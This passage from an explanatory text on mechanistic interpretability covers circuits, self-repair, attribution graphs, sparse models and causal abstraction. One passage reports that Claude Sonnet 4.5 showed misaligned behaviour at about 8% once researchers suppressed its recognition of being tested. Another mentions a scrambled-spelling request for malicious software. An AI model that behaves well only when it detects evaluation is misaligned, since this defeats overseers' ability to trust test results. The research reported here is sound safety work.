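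- **Writing the answer.** Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two other groups of heads do not fit the procedure. Two negative heads lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. Eight backup heads take over the copying if the name movers are missing.

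Each group has a simpler job than the whole task, and the order of the jobs matters, as Cummins's account requires, so this explains much more than a list of important parts would. The experiments also revealed details that the three-step procedure doesn't specify. The heads that discard "John" pass on both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect on where the name movers attend.

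To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation on sentences containing three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's score. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this test could not show which heads the model really uses.

They therefore added a harder test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should affect both equally. The circuit passed when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging choice of heads, the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Later ablations by Vaidvanathan and colleagues also showed that heads outside the circuit affect the answer.

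The account also leaves out what the MLP layers contribute, and explains only how attention heads move the information about names. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place throughout, and found that the model could not do the task when they removed all of them except the first.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, it should struggle when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without them. Adding a sentence about John rather than Mary lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

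### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers, expecting the circuit to fail, and the score fell by only 5%. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

Dropout cannot fully explain this compensation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind between attention layers in language models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation across models of different sizes and families, including for many heads in their later layers. The study measured it over a million tokens of ordinary text in one of the models, so it is not limited to sentences about Mary and John. The compensation is usually incomplete.

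*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the indirect-object task to the two negative heads rather than to backups. The negative heads push down the name that the name movers promote. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads push down less, so the score partly recovers even though the negative heads have not taken over the copying.

Self-repair can mislead researchers who rely on ablation. Suppose that head A normally adds 9 points to the score for the right answer and head B adds 1, but B adds 8 when A is removed. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 2 points, even though A normally contributes 9.

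| Heads present | Added by A | Added by B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A only | 9 | – | 9 |
| B only | – | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | – | – | 0 |

Removing head A lowers the score only from 10 to 8, so A looks much less important than it is. Removing head B as well lowers the score by another 8, which makes B look much more important than it is in the intact model, where it supplies only a tenth of the score. B would even pass the usual test of sufficiency, because it preserves 80% of the score alone.

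The researcher can detect the problem by comparing A's direct contribution to the output, which is 9 points, with the drop of 2 points when A is removed. The 7-point difference is the amount of self-repair.

Self-repair counts against the idea that each part makes a fixed contribution, but the parts still have definite functions. A backup head copies a name when the name movers don't, which is a context-dependent function of the kind Burnston describes. McGrath and colleagues also found that the layers of language models are typically rather loosely coupled, since removing one attention layer directly affected only a few later layers. That is closer to Simon's near-decomposable systems than to a system in which everything depends on everything else.

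### Single weights whose removal ruins a model

Self-repair does not protect language models from every small loss. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that deleting one particular weight, out of billions, can leave a language model unable to produce coherent text. The same model may lose thousands of other weights with little effect.

This is an extreme case of dependence on a single part, but it is weak evidence for a division into functions. Cutting a computer's power cable stops every program, including the word processor, even though the cable does no word processing. Finding a part that every capacity needs explains little about how any one of them works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends testing whether a part is specific to a behaviour by checking whether removing it also impairs unrelated behaviours.

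How much performance drops when a part is removed is therefore a poor guide to that part's role. Removing a name mover may change almost nothing even though it contributes heavily to one task, while removing a weight with no particular connection to that task may leave the model unable to do it.

### Tracing one answer through a model

Attention heads and MLP layers are large parts that may do different things on different texts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that uses features instead. For a given prompt, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the model's next token. The method has four steps:

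1. Researchers train a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLP layers from a large list of features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. They run the model on the prompt and substitute the features for the MLP layers. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original, they add an error term that makes up the difference.
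3. They hold fixed where each attention head looks. For this one prompt, the input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and error terms, and loses about 20% of what the graph explained.

The sums in the third step make the graph a kind of linear decomposition, but only for one prompt, because on another prompt different features are active and the attention heads attend to different positions.

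*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features activated features that make the model more likely to say "Austin". The model used a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

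A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features almost unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

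This experiment is some of the best evidence that a large language model's capacities can divide into simpler ones. Finding the state and finding its capital are distinct steps, and the researchers could change the result of one without breaking the other. The experiment also avoids the weakness of simple ablation, because damage alone would be very unlikely to make the model output the capital of California.

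Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method together. They describe this work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their accounts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they do not show how well the method works on a typical prompt.

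Error terms are one reason for the failures. An error term influences later features, but nothing in the graph explains the error term itself, so researchers cannot trace its influence any further back. Ameisen and colleagues measured this problem in an 18-layer model with 10 million features. On average, 80% of the input to the graph's important points came from features or tokens rather than errors, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer all the way back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because the losses accumulate. If 80% is traceable at each step, only 64% is traceable over two steps.

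These are averages, and the errors can be much worse on unusual text. When a user used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not determine what caused the refusal.

The error terms also hide how much the substitute differs from the model. Without them, the best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the model on only half of a set of test prompts. Adding them makes the outputs match exactly, but only because they supply whatever was missing. Even then, when Ameisen and colleagues altered the same features in both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that.

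The method also does not explain attention, because it takes the heads' attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced this prediction, but it does not show that the heads attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

For the same reason, an attribution graph would miss most of the indirect-object circuit. It could show that "Mary" reached the output, but not how other heads make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", which is the interesting part of the explanation.

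Features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. To handle this, the researchers usually group related features by hand. This makes a graph readable, but the resulting steps depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths operating in parallel on almost every prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, one path estimates the sum and another computes its last digit. If, for 47 + 38, the first path narrows the answer to the numbers from 80 to 89 and the second determines that it ends in 5, the answer must be 85.

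In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had found a finer division of labour in other language models. They traced arithmetic to a small share of the models' neurons, each of which implements a simple rule of thumb. For example, a neuron might become active when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, and raise the logits of the answers that this makes more likely. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm for arithmetic or memorised answers alone.

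To see how such rules can produce an exact answer, suppose that four neurons respond to 47 + 38. Each adds 1 to the logits of the answers it favours:

- answers from 80 to 99
- answers from 70 to 89
- answers ending in 5
- odd answers.

The answer 85 gets 4 points, and no other answer gets more than 3. For example, 75 is outside the first range, 95 is outside the second, and 83 does not end in 5. No single neuron computes the sum, and 85 can be identified only by combining information from several neurons.

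The example also shows why ablation can give confusing results in such a system. Removing the neuron for odd answers leaves 85 ahead by 3 points to 2, but removing the neuron for answers ending in 5 leaves it tied with 81, 83, 87 and 89. A neuron's importance depends on which other rules cover the same problem, so the neuron for odd answers could be essential for a different sum.

The capacity to add divides here into simpler capacities, each belonging to an identifiable neuron, though a holist can fairly point out that no single neuron can add. This decomposition lacks organisation, because the rules work in no particular order and the model just adds up their effects. By Cummins's measures, it therefore explains less than the account of modular addition, in which an integral shows why the neurons' contributions must produce the right answer. With a bag of rules, researchers have to check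 that the rules happen to cover the problems the model gets right.

Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that larger models may also have more general mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues found that some features active in addition problems are also active in very different texts that require the model to add. Rules of thumb tied to one question format would not apply across such different texts. But the finding is compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' account, because a model could reuse a collection of rules in many settings.

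### Models trained with very few connections

The methods described so far try to untangle a model after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models to be less tangled from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

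The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely impaired the model's performance on the task, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

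One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a string of text in Python, which must match the one that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the point where the string ends. The circuit has only nine connections, and the researchers could explain all of them.

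Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list with one opening bracket averages 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the circuit predicts one closing bracket. A nested list has two opening brackets and averages 0.2, so the circuit predicts two.

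This method should produce errors on long lists. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that their model does make this mistake. They could also make it add an unnecessary bracket by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability fail on long lists too, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way.

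The prediction about the model's mistakes is better evidence for the circuit than the circuit's success on the original task, because a circuit could reproduce the model's correct answers without making the same mistakes.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it unlikely that models of this kind will ever match the most capable ones.

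More complicated tasks also produced less tidy circuits. The parts that close a string have 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. The six main channels that count brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

A clear circuit in a sparse model shows that a network can perform the task in separable steps, but not that an ordinary network does so. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with additional layers that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string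 with a single quotation mark. The same approach had a weaker effect in the one other task they report.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, but could not do this in ordinary models. Individual weights are therefore useful parts for explaining a model only if training has made them so.

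### Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens

Most of these circuits explain the choice of a single token, such as "Mary", "Austin" or a quotation mark. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most methods for finding circuits still explained single-token choices in late 2026, and it remained hard to identify the computations behind behaviour that extends over many tokens. Refusing a request, writing a proof and summarising a report all extend over many tokens. A researcher could draw a separate graph for each of the 300 tokens in a summary, but would still have to explain how those choices together make a good summary.

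A model can settle part of a longer passage in advance, so activity at one position can help to explain a whole line. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming poem whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. That line normally ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

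Another approach judges the whole text instead of one token. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this for behaviours acquired through fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The researchers record whether a behaviour such as refusal appears anywhere in the model's answer. They pair each prompt with a copy without the element that triggers the behaviour, and rank the components by how much they account for the difference. They then use separate prompts to decide how many of the top-ranked components belong to the circuit.

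This method can identify components that matter for a behaviour regardless of how the model words its answer. To explain how those components produce the answer step by step, researchers would also need to follow what the model passes from one token to the next.

Patching results are also harder to interpret in many current language models, which replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Patching an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers use. If the output changes, a researcher has to work out whether the part itself was responsible or whether the patch sent the computation through different experts.

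## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

More than one circuit can pass every test. In the indirect-object task, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well as the full circuit of 26 heads. When several decompositions fit the same network, it may be that only one describes how the network works, or that several do. To tell which, researchers first need to define what it means for a decomposition to fit.

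### Matching an algorithm to a network

One popular definition is causal abstraction. An investigator writes a simple algorithm for a task and proposes a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of items. The right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and compares the two results.

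Suppose the input is A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". Researchers then run the network on D, E, F, F, where the left pair doesn't match. They copy the activations that supposedly represent whether the left pair matches from this run into the run on A, A, B, C. In the algorithm, the same swap means neither pair matches, so the answer becomes "yes". The network passes if its answer also becomes "yes". Researchers repeat this with many inputs and report the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts correctly.

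The procedure resembles activation patching, which shows that a part matters, but a successful swap is also evidence that the part represents a particular variable.

### Accounts that pass the same tests

More than one account fits even the two-unit exclusive-or network. In the account given earlier, h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 detects whether both are, and the network answers 1 if h1 minus twice h2 is above 0.5. Alternatively, h1 could represent whether at least one input is on, so the network answers 1 when at least one is on but not both. Both accounts correctly predict whether the network answers 0 or 1 after every possible swap. For example, copying h1 from (1,1) into a run on (1,0) sets h1 to 2 and leaves h2 at 0. h1 minus twice h2 is then 2, so the network answers 1, as both accounts predict.

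These accounts are compatible, because "at least one" is a less detailed version of the count. Another way to compute exclusive-or is to check whether only the first input is on, check whether only the second is on, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. This algorithm doesn't fit the network, because the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) produce identical activations in h1 and h2, and no mapping from those activations could distinguish the two checks.

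Other networks allow more rival accounts. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues demonstrated that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that a single algorithm can fit different parts of a network's activation space. An investigator who finds an algorithm that fits part of a network therefore can't assume that either the algorithm or the part is unique.

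### Mappings that can fit anything

Sutter and colleagues proved a stronger result. If the mapping can be as complicated as the investigator likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given a few assumptions. Two of them do most of the work:

- Every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
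- For every possible answer, each layer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.

The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They proved that the first almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if the numbers are exact. The second can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

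To see the idea behind the proof, imagine a different exclusive-or network, in which all four inputs produce different activations. An investigator wants to show that it uses the "only the first" and "only the second" checks:

1. The mapping recognises each of the four patterns and assigns it the right results for the two checks. Both checks fail for (0,0) and (1,1), so the mapping uses some spare activations to keep these inputs apart.
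2. The investigator copies the result of the first check from (1,0) into a run on (0,1). Both checks now succeed, which no real input could bring about. The algorithm's answer is 1.
3. The mapping has to convert this impossible combination back into activations. It can use any spare pattern that the rest of the network turns into a 1, and the second assumption guarantees that one exists.

The swap succeeds only because the investigator chose a mapping that makes it succeed. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting, since choosing such a mapping requires complete knowledge of how the network responds to each pattern.

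### Explaining networks that cannot do the task

The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers could find such a mapping in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings. They compared mappings that assign variables to individual neurons, linear mappings that can use any directions in activation space, and nonlinear mappings that are small neural networks.

The network for the task with two pairs had three layers of 16 units. With linear mappings, the natural algorithm fitted the third layer much worse than the first two. An investigator might conclude that the third layer no longer keeps the results of the two checks separate. But with a nonlinear mapping, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings also predicted more than 80% of swaps correctly in an untrained network with random weights.

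The researchers also tested language models, using sentences like the ones about Mary and John and an algorithm whose only variable is the order in which the names appear. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Nonlinear mappings nevertheless fitted the algorithm to models of every size. The fit was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all, so it must have come from the mapping rather than the model. A linear mapping came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

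Fitting an algorithm was sometimes harder. In the task with two pairs, an algorithm that only stores a copy of the first item scored about 50% with every kind of mapping, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear mapping was too small, because the network seemed to retain the item.

The language-model mappings also failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the mapping's training data. A mapping that captured how a model represents the order of names should work for any names. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a mapping that has only memorised its examples.

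### What a linear mapping does and does not establish

If researchers allow only linear mappings, finding a fit is informative, because many algorithms and networks will not fit. But the variables found through a linear mapping can still interact, so the decomposition itself need not be linear. In the task with two pairs, the last step compares the results of the two checks, so the effect of each result depends entirely on the other.

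The restriction to linear mappings also needs a justification. A linear mapping will miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku avoid this problem even though they lie on a curve, because a linear mapping can pick out the six dimensions that contain almost all of the curve. Other representations may be harder to find this way. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, which found that some recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) store sequences nonlinearly.

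One argument for linear mappings is that each unit first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can immediately use any variable that a weighted sum can recover. A more complicated mapping may attribute to a layer a result that the network would need several more layers to compute. This is a good reason to try linear mappings first, but it doesn't prove that networks use only what a linear mapping can find, since several layers together can extract more.

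Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, small models trained to read a property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to work out the property by itself, even if the network makes no use of it. Some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, and others weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but the debate was never settled.

Sutter and colleagues suspect that language models do represent the order of names linearly, because the linear mapping's score rose as the model learned the task. They admit they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so the mapping too may have partly learned the task. They recommend deciding case by case which mappings to allow.

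### How hard circuits are to find

Researchers could deal with rival explanations more easily if they could list and compare every circuit that passes. But there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. A large number of candidates doesn't always make a search hard, since the burglar with the defective safe faced an enormous number of combinations too but could solve the dials one at a time.

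In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) use complexity theory to study whether circuit searches have shortcuts of this kind. Complexity theory examines how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size. A typical question is whether a network contains a circuit below a certain size that can do a task alone. In the worst case, even basic questions about finding circuits are intractable for standard neural networks, and accepting approximate answers doesn't help.

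A worst-case result means that no efficient method works for every possible network. Theorists usually prove such results by showing how to build a difficult puzzle into the problem, so that any method that always solved the problem quickly would also solve the puzzle. Networks trained on text or images don't arise in this way, and they may have regularities that make the search easier, such as the loose coupling that McGrath and colleagues found between layers. Researchers can also train networks to have few connections, as Gao and colleagues did.

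The worst-case result therefore doesn't show that typical circuits are impossible to find, let alone that they don't exist. But researchers who find a circuit with a fast approximate method usually can't be sure that it is the smallest, or that no other circuit would work as well.

### Different decompositions for different purposes

Perhaps researchers should not expect a single correct decomposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that each network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explanation describes how ion channels open and close to produce it.

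Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene, which depends partly on what the researchers want to do. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, the fact that larger autoencoders find different features would be a problem only if there were one true list of features.

The eight-unit Hopfield network supports this view, because its two exact divisions don't conflict. The division by memory helps an investigator who wants to erase a pattern, and the division by group helps one who wants to know which units determine the recalled pattern.

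Pluralism helps less when explanations predict different experimental results. A device that multiplies by repeated addition doesn't also use the column method, and its timings show which method it uses. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such evidence in unusual cases and error patterns. For example, the sparse model that counts brackets makes mistakes on long lists, which would be surprising if it kept an exact count. Pluralism also doesn't justify the mappings that fitted untrained language models. They couldn't predict what would happen with new names, so they were poor explanations by pluralism's own standards.

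### Preferring shorter descriptions

Another way to choose between accurate decompositions is to prefer the shortest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) formalise this preference in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. An explanation must describe each part accurately enough to reconstruct what it does, and the descriptions must combine to give the behaviour of the whole. Among explanations that meet a chosen standard of accuracy, they prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to write down.

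Their example is a classifier that uses 64 input features to score two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight, and 16 bits for each component or connection in a diagram of the classifier.

| Description | Weights | Components and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts with a shared step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

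In the middle description, 32 of the features pass through a shared step that sends four numbers to both parts. The colour part doesn't need these numbers, and removing its connection to the shared step saves eight weights without changing what the classifier does. The shortest description also shows that the network classifies animals and colours separately.

Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bits they assign to each element of a description is arbitrary. The description with separate parts is shorter than the one with a shared step whatever values are chosen, because it needs fewer weights and a smaller diagram. But whether it is shorter than the single block depends on those values. If each component or connection took 80 bits, the single block would take 2,288 bits and the separate parts 2,320. The rule can therefore select a best description only after someone has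 decided how to measure length.

Measuring length also helps with the problem of unrestricted mappings. Gauderis and colleagues count the length of the translation from the parts' behaviour into human terms, and a translation that treats every pattern of activations as a special case would be extremely long. Like the compact guarantees for modular addition, their rule favours explanations that describe structure over those that list cases.

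A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that compressing a computer file doesn't make its contents any clearer. Gauderis and colleagues therefore separate the length of a decomposition, which a computer can try to reduce, from the effort of interpreting it, which depends on the reader. A shorter decomposition is better only if the reduction in length outweighs any added effort of interpretation.

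### Whether people can understand what networks learn

Gauderis and colleagues expect compression to make networks easier to interpret partly because of a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems that have learned to explain the world, as networks may have. In its weak form, it is that people can understand most of it. They might need a long time, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, but they hold that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it.

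They argue that a network that handles new data well contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the steps it actually performs, and that this explanation is unique. A researcher's account should match those steps layer by layer, not just give the same outputs. Their reasoning adapts the "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world. It would also be a miracle if a false account of the network correctly predicted each layer's activations and the effects of changing them.

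This is a good reason to think a successful network contains something to explain. It is a weaker reason to think only one explanation is correct, because accounts with different levels of detail can all succeed, as they do for the exclusive-or network. The argument also depends on how hard it is for a false account to succeed. If the mapping is unrestricted, even a false account can get a perfect score on swaps.

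Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what its readers already understand and what they want to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly. A network could therefore perform a single set of steps and still have several good explanations.

The conjecture could be false if networks rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a network's behaviour but which people could never understand. An unfamiliar concept is not alien if people can learn it. One important alien concept would refute the strong form of the conjecture, but to refute the weak form, such concepts would have to account for most of the network's important behaviour.

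Showing that a concept is alien would be hard, because researchers who don't understand it may not have found the right explanation yet. Better evidence would be a component whose effects researchers could reliably measure and control, but whose response to new cases nobody could learn to predict, even after long training with examples.

A capacity that worked well on new inputs would also count against the conjecture if every accurate description of how it worked were almost as long as the list of weights. Gauderis and colleagues likewise say that failure to find a shorter description, using a measure of length that favours interpretable parts, indicates that the conjecture fails for that model. But a failed search is weak evidence, because finding a shorter description may be intractable even if one exists.

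The conjecture is also too vague to test properly. It covers only systems "within some explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define both that class and what counts as "most" of a network's behaviour. Until someone defines the class, a defender could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the network falls outside it.

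## Explanations that do not divide the network into parts

A network that relied on concepts unfamiliar to humans, or that had no short accurate description, would be very hard to explain part by part. Researchers could still try to explain its capacities by describing the joint activity of all its units, deriving its behaviour from averages over many units, or showing how training produced it.

### The geometry of a population

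The activation vector of a layer with 1,000 units is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Some neuroscientists explain cognition by the shape of such spaces and how a brain's activity moves through them. This is sometimes called the Hopfieldian view, after John Hopfield. The rival Sherringtonian view explains cognition by specific neurons and their connections. It is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from one nerve cell to the next. Hopfieldians accept that neurons produce the population's activity, but they think it matters little which neurons these are. They expect researchers who record a different sample of cells to find the same path through the space.

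In one experiment, monkeys had to remember two pictures in order. Researchers recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex and estimated the number of independent ways in which the cells' joint activity varied. This number was lower when the monkeys made mistakes. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the cells' responses to particular combinations of conditions. A property of the whole population therefore helps explain the mistakes.

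The exclusive-or task shows why extra dimensions are useful. If we plot the four inputs as the corners of a square, the two whose correct output is 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Adding a third coordinate, z, that is 1 only when both inputs are on lifts (1,1) above the square, and the plane x1 + x2 − 2z = 0.5 then separates the two groups. The geometry explains why the task needs a coordinate like z, and the functional decomposition shows that the unit h2 supplies z in the exclusive-or network.

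In a language model, researchers can find a direction for a property by averaging the activations on prompts that have it and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. Suppose two units average (3, 1) on prompts that look like tests and (1, 1) on ordinary prompts. The direction d is then (2, 0). To measure the property in an activation vector a, researchers calculate d · a, which is 6 for the test average and 2 for the ordinary average. To steer the model, they add or subtract a multiple of d. Subtracting d from the test average, (3, 1), gives the ordinary average, (1, 1).

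In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used steering to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour on their existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods, because steering worked better here than more complex techniques.

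The experiment is good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test. It does not explain how the model recognises a test, or how recognising one changes its answers. Subtracting any large direction might disturb a model, so the evidence is stronger if subtracting other directions of the same size doesn't have this effect.

### Averages over many units

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. Physicists derive it for an infinite number of particles, but it works for real gases because random differences between molecules average out. The typical error in an average of N independent quantities shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it is a tenth of a single quantity's variation when N is 100 and a thousandth when N is a million.

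Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a similar theory of neural networks, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It mostly describes averages and other coarse quantities. For a very wide layer, for example, theorists can track the distribution of weights across all its units and ignore individual units.

This approach can predict whether units will specialise. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that trained a network of 200 units to match the output of a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three units used. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved, because tiny changes in the weights were enough to correct the output. Theorists call the first kind of training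 "rich" and the second "lazy". After lazy training, the units still have nearly random weights, so there is little reason to expect any of them to have specialised.

The same theory helps engineers choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best rate normally falls as a network gets wider, but with a different scaling of the weights and steps it stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore find it on a small network, which takes less computation, and use it for a large one.

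Scaling laws are another example. A network's error falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. If the error were proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, ten times as much computing power would always reduce it by about 11%. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings. A scaling law also predicts only the overall error, and networks with many different sets of capacities could have the same overall error.

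Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that the gas analogy can explain how brains perform complicated tasks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. This suggests that averages are suitable for artificial networks only when the units are similar in the ways that matter. Neurons that share a frequency in modular addition meet this condition because they differ mainly in phase, and an integral describes their total. The heads that complete sentences about Mary and John don't meet it, because some copy a name and others suppress it, a difference that an average over all 144 heads would hide.

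### How training produces a capacity

Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining both networks and brains by their architecture, their objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and their learning rule. Their reason is that experts cannot say how the millions of trained weights in an object-recognition network distinguish a cat from a dog, but they understand the code that defines the network and its training well enough to adapt it to new problems. That code can be fewer than 100 lines long.

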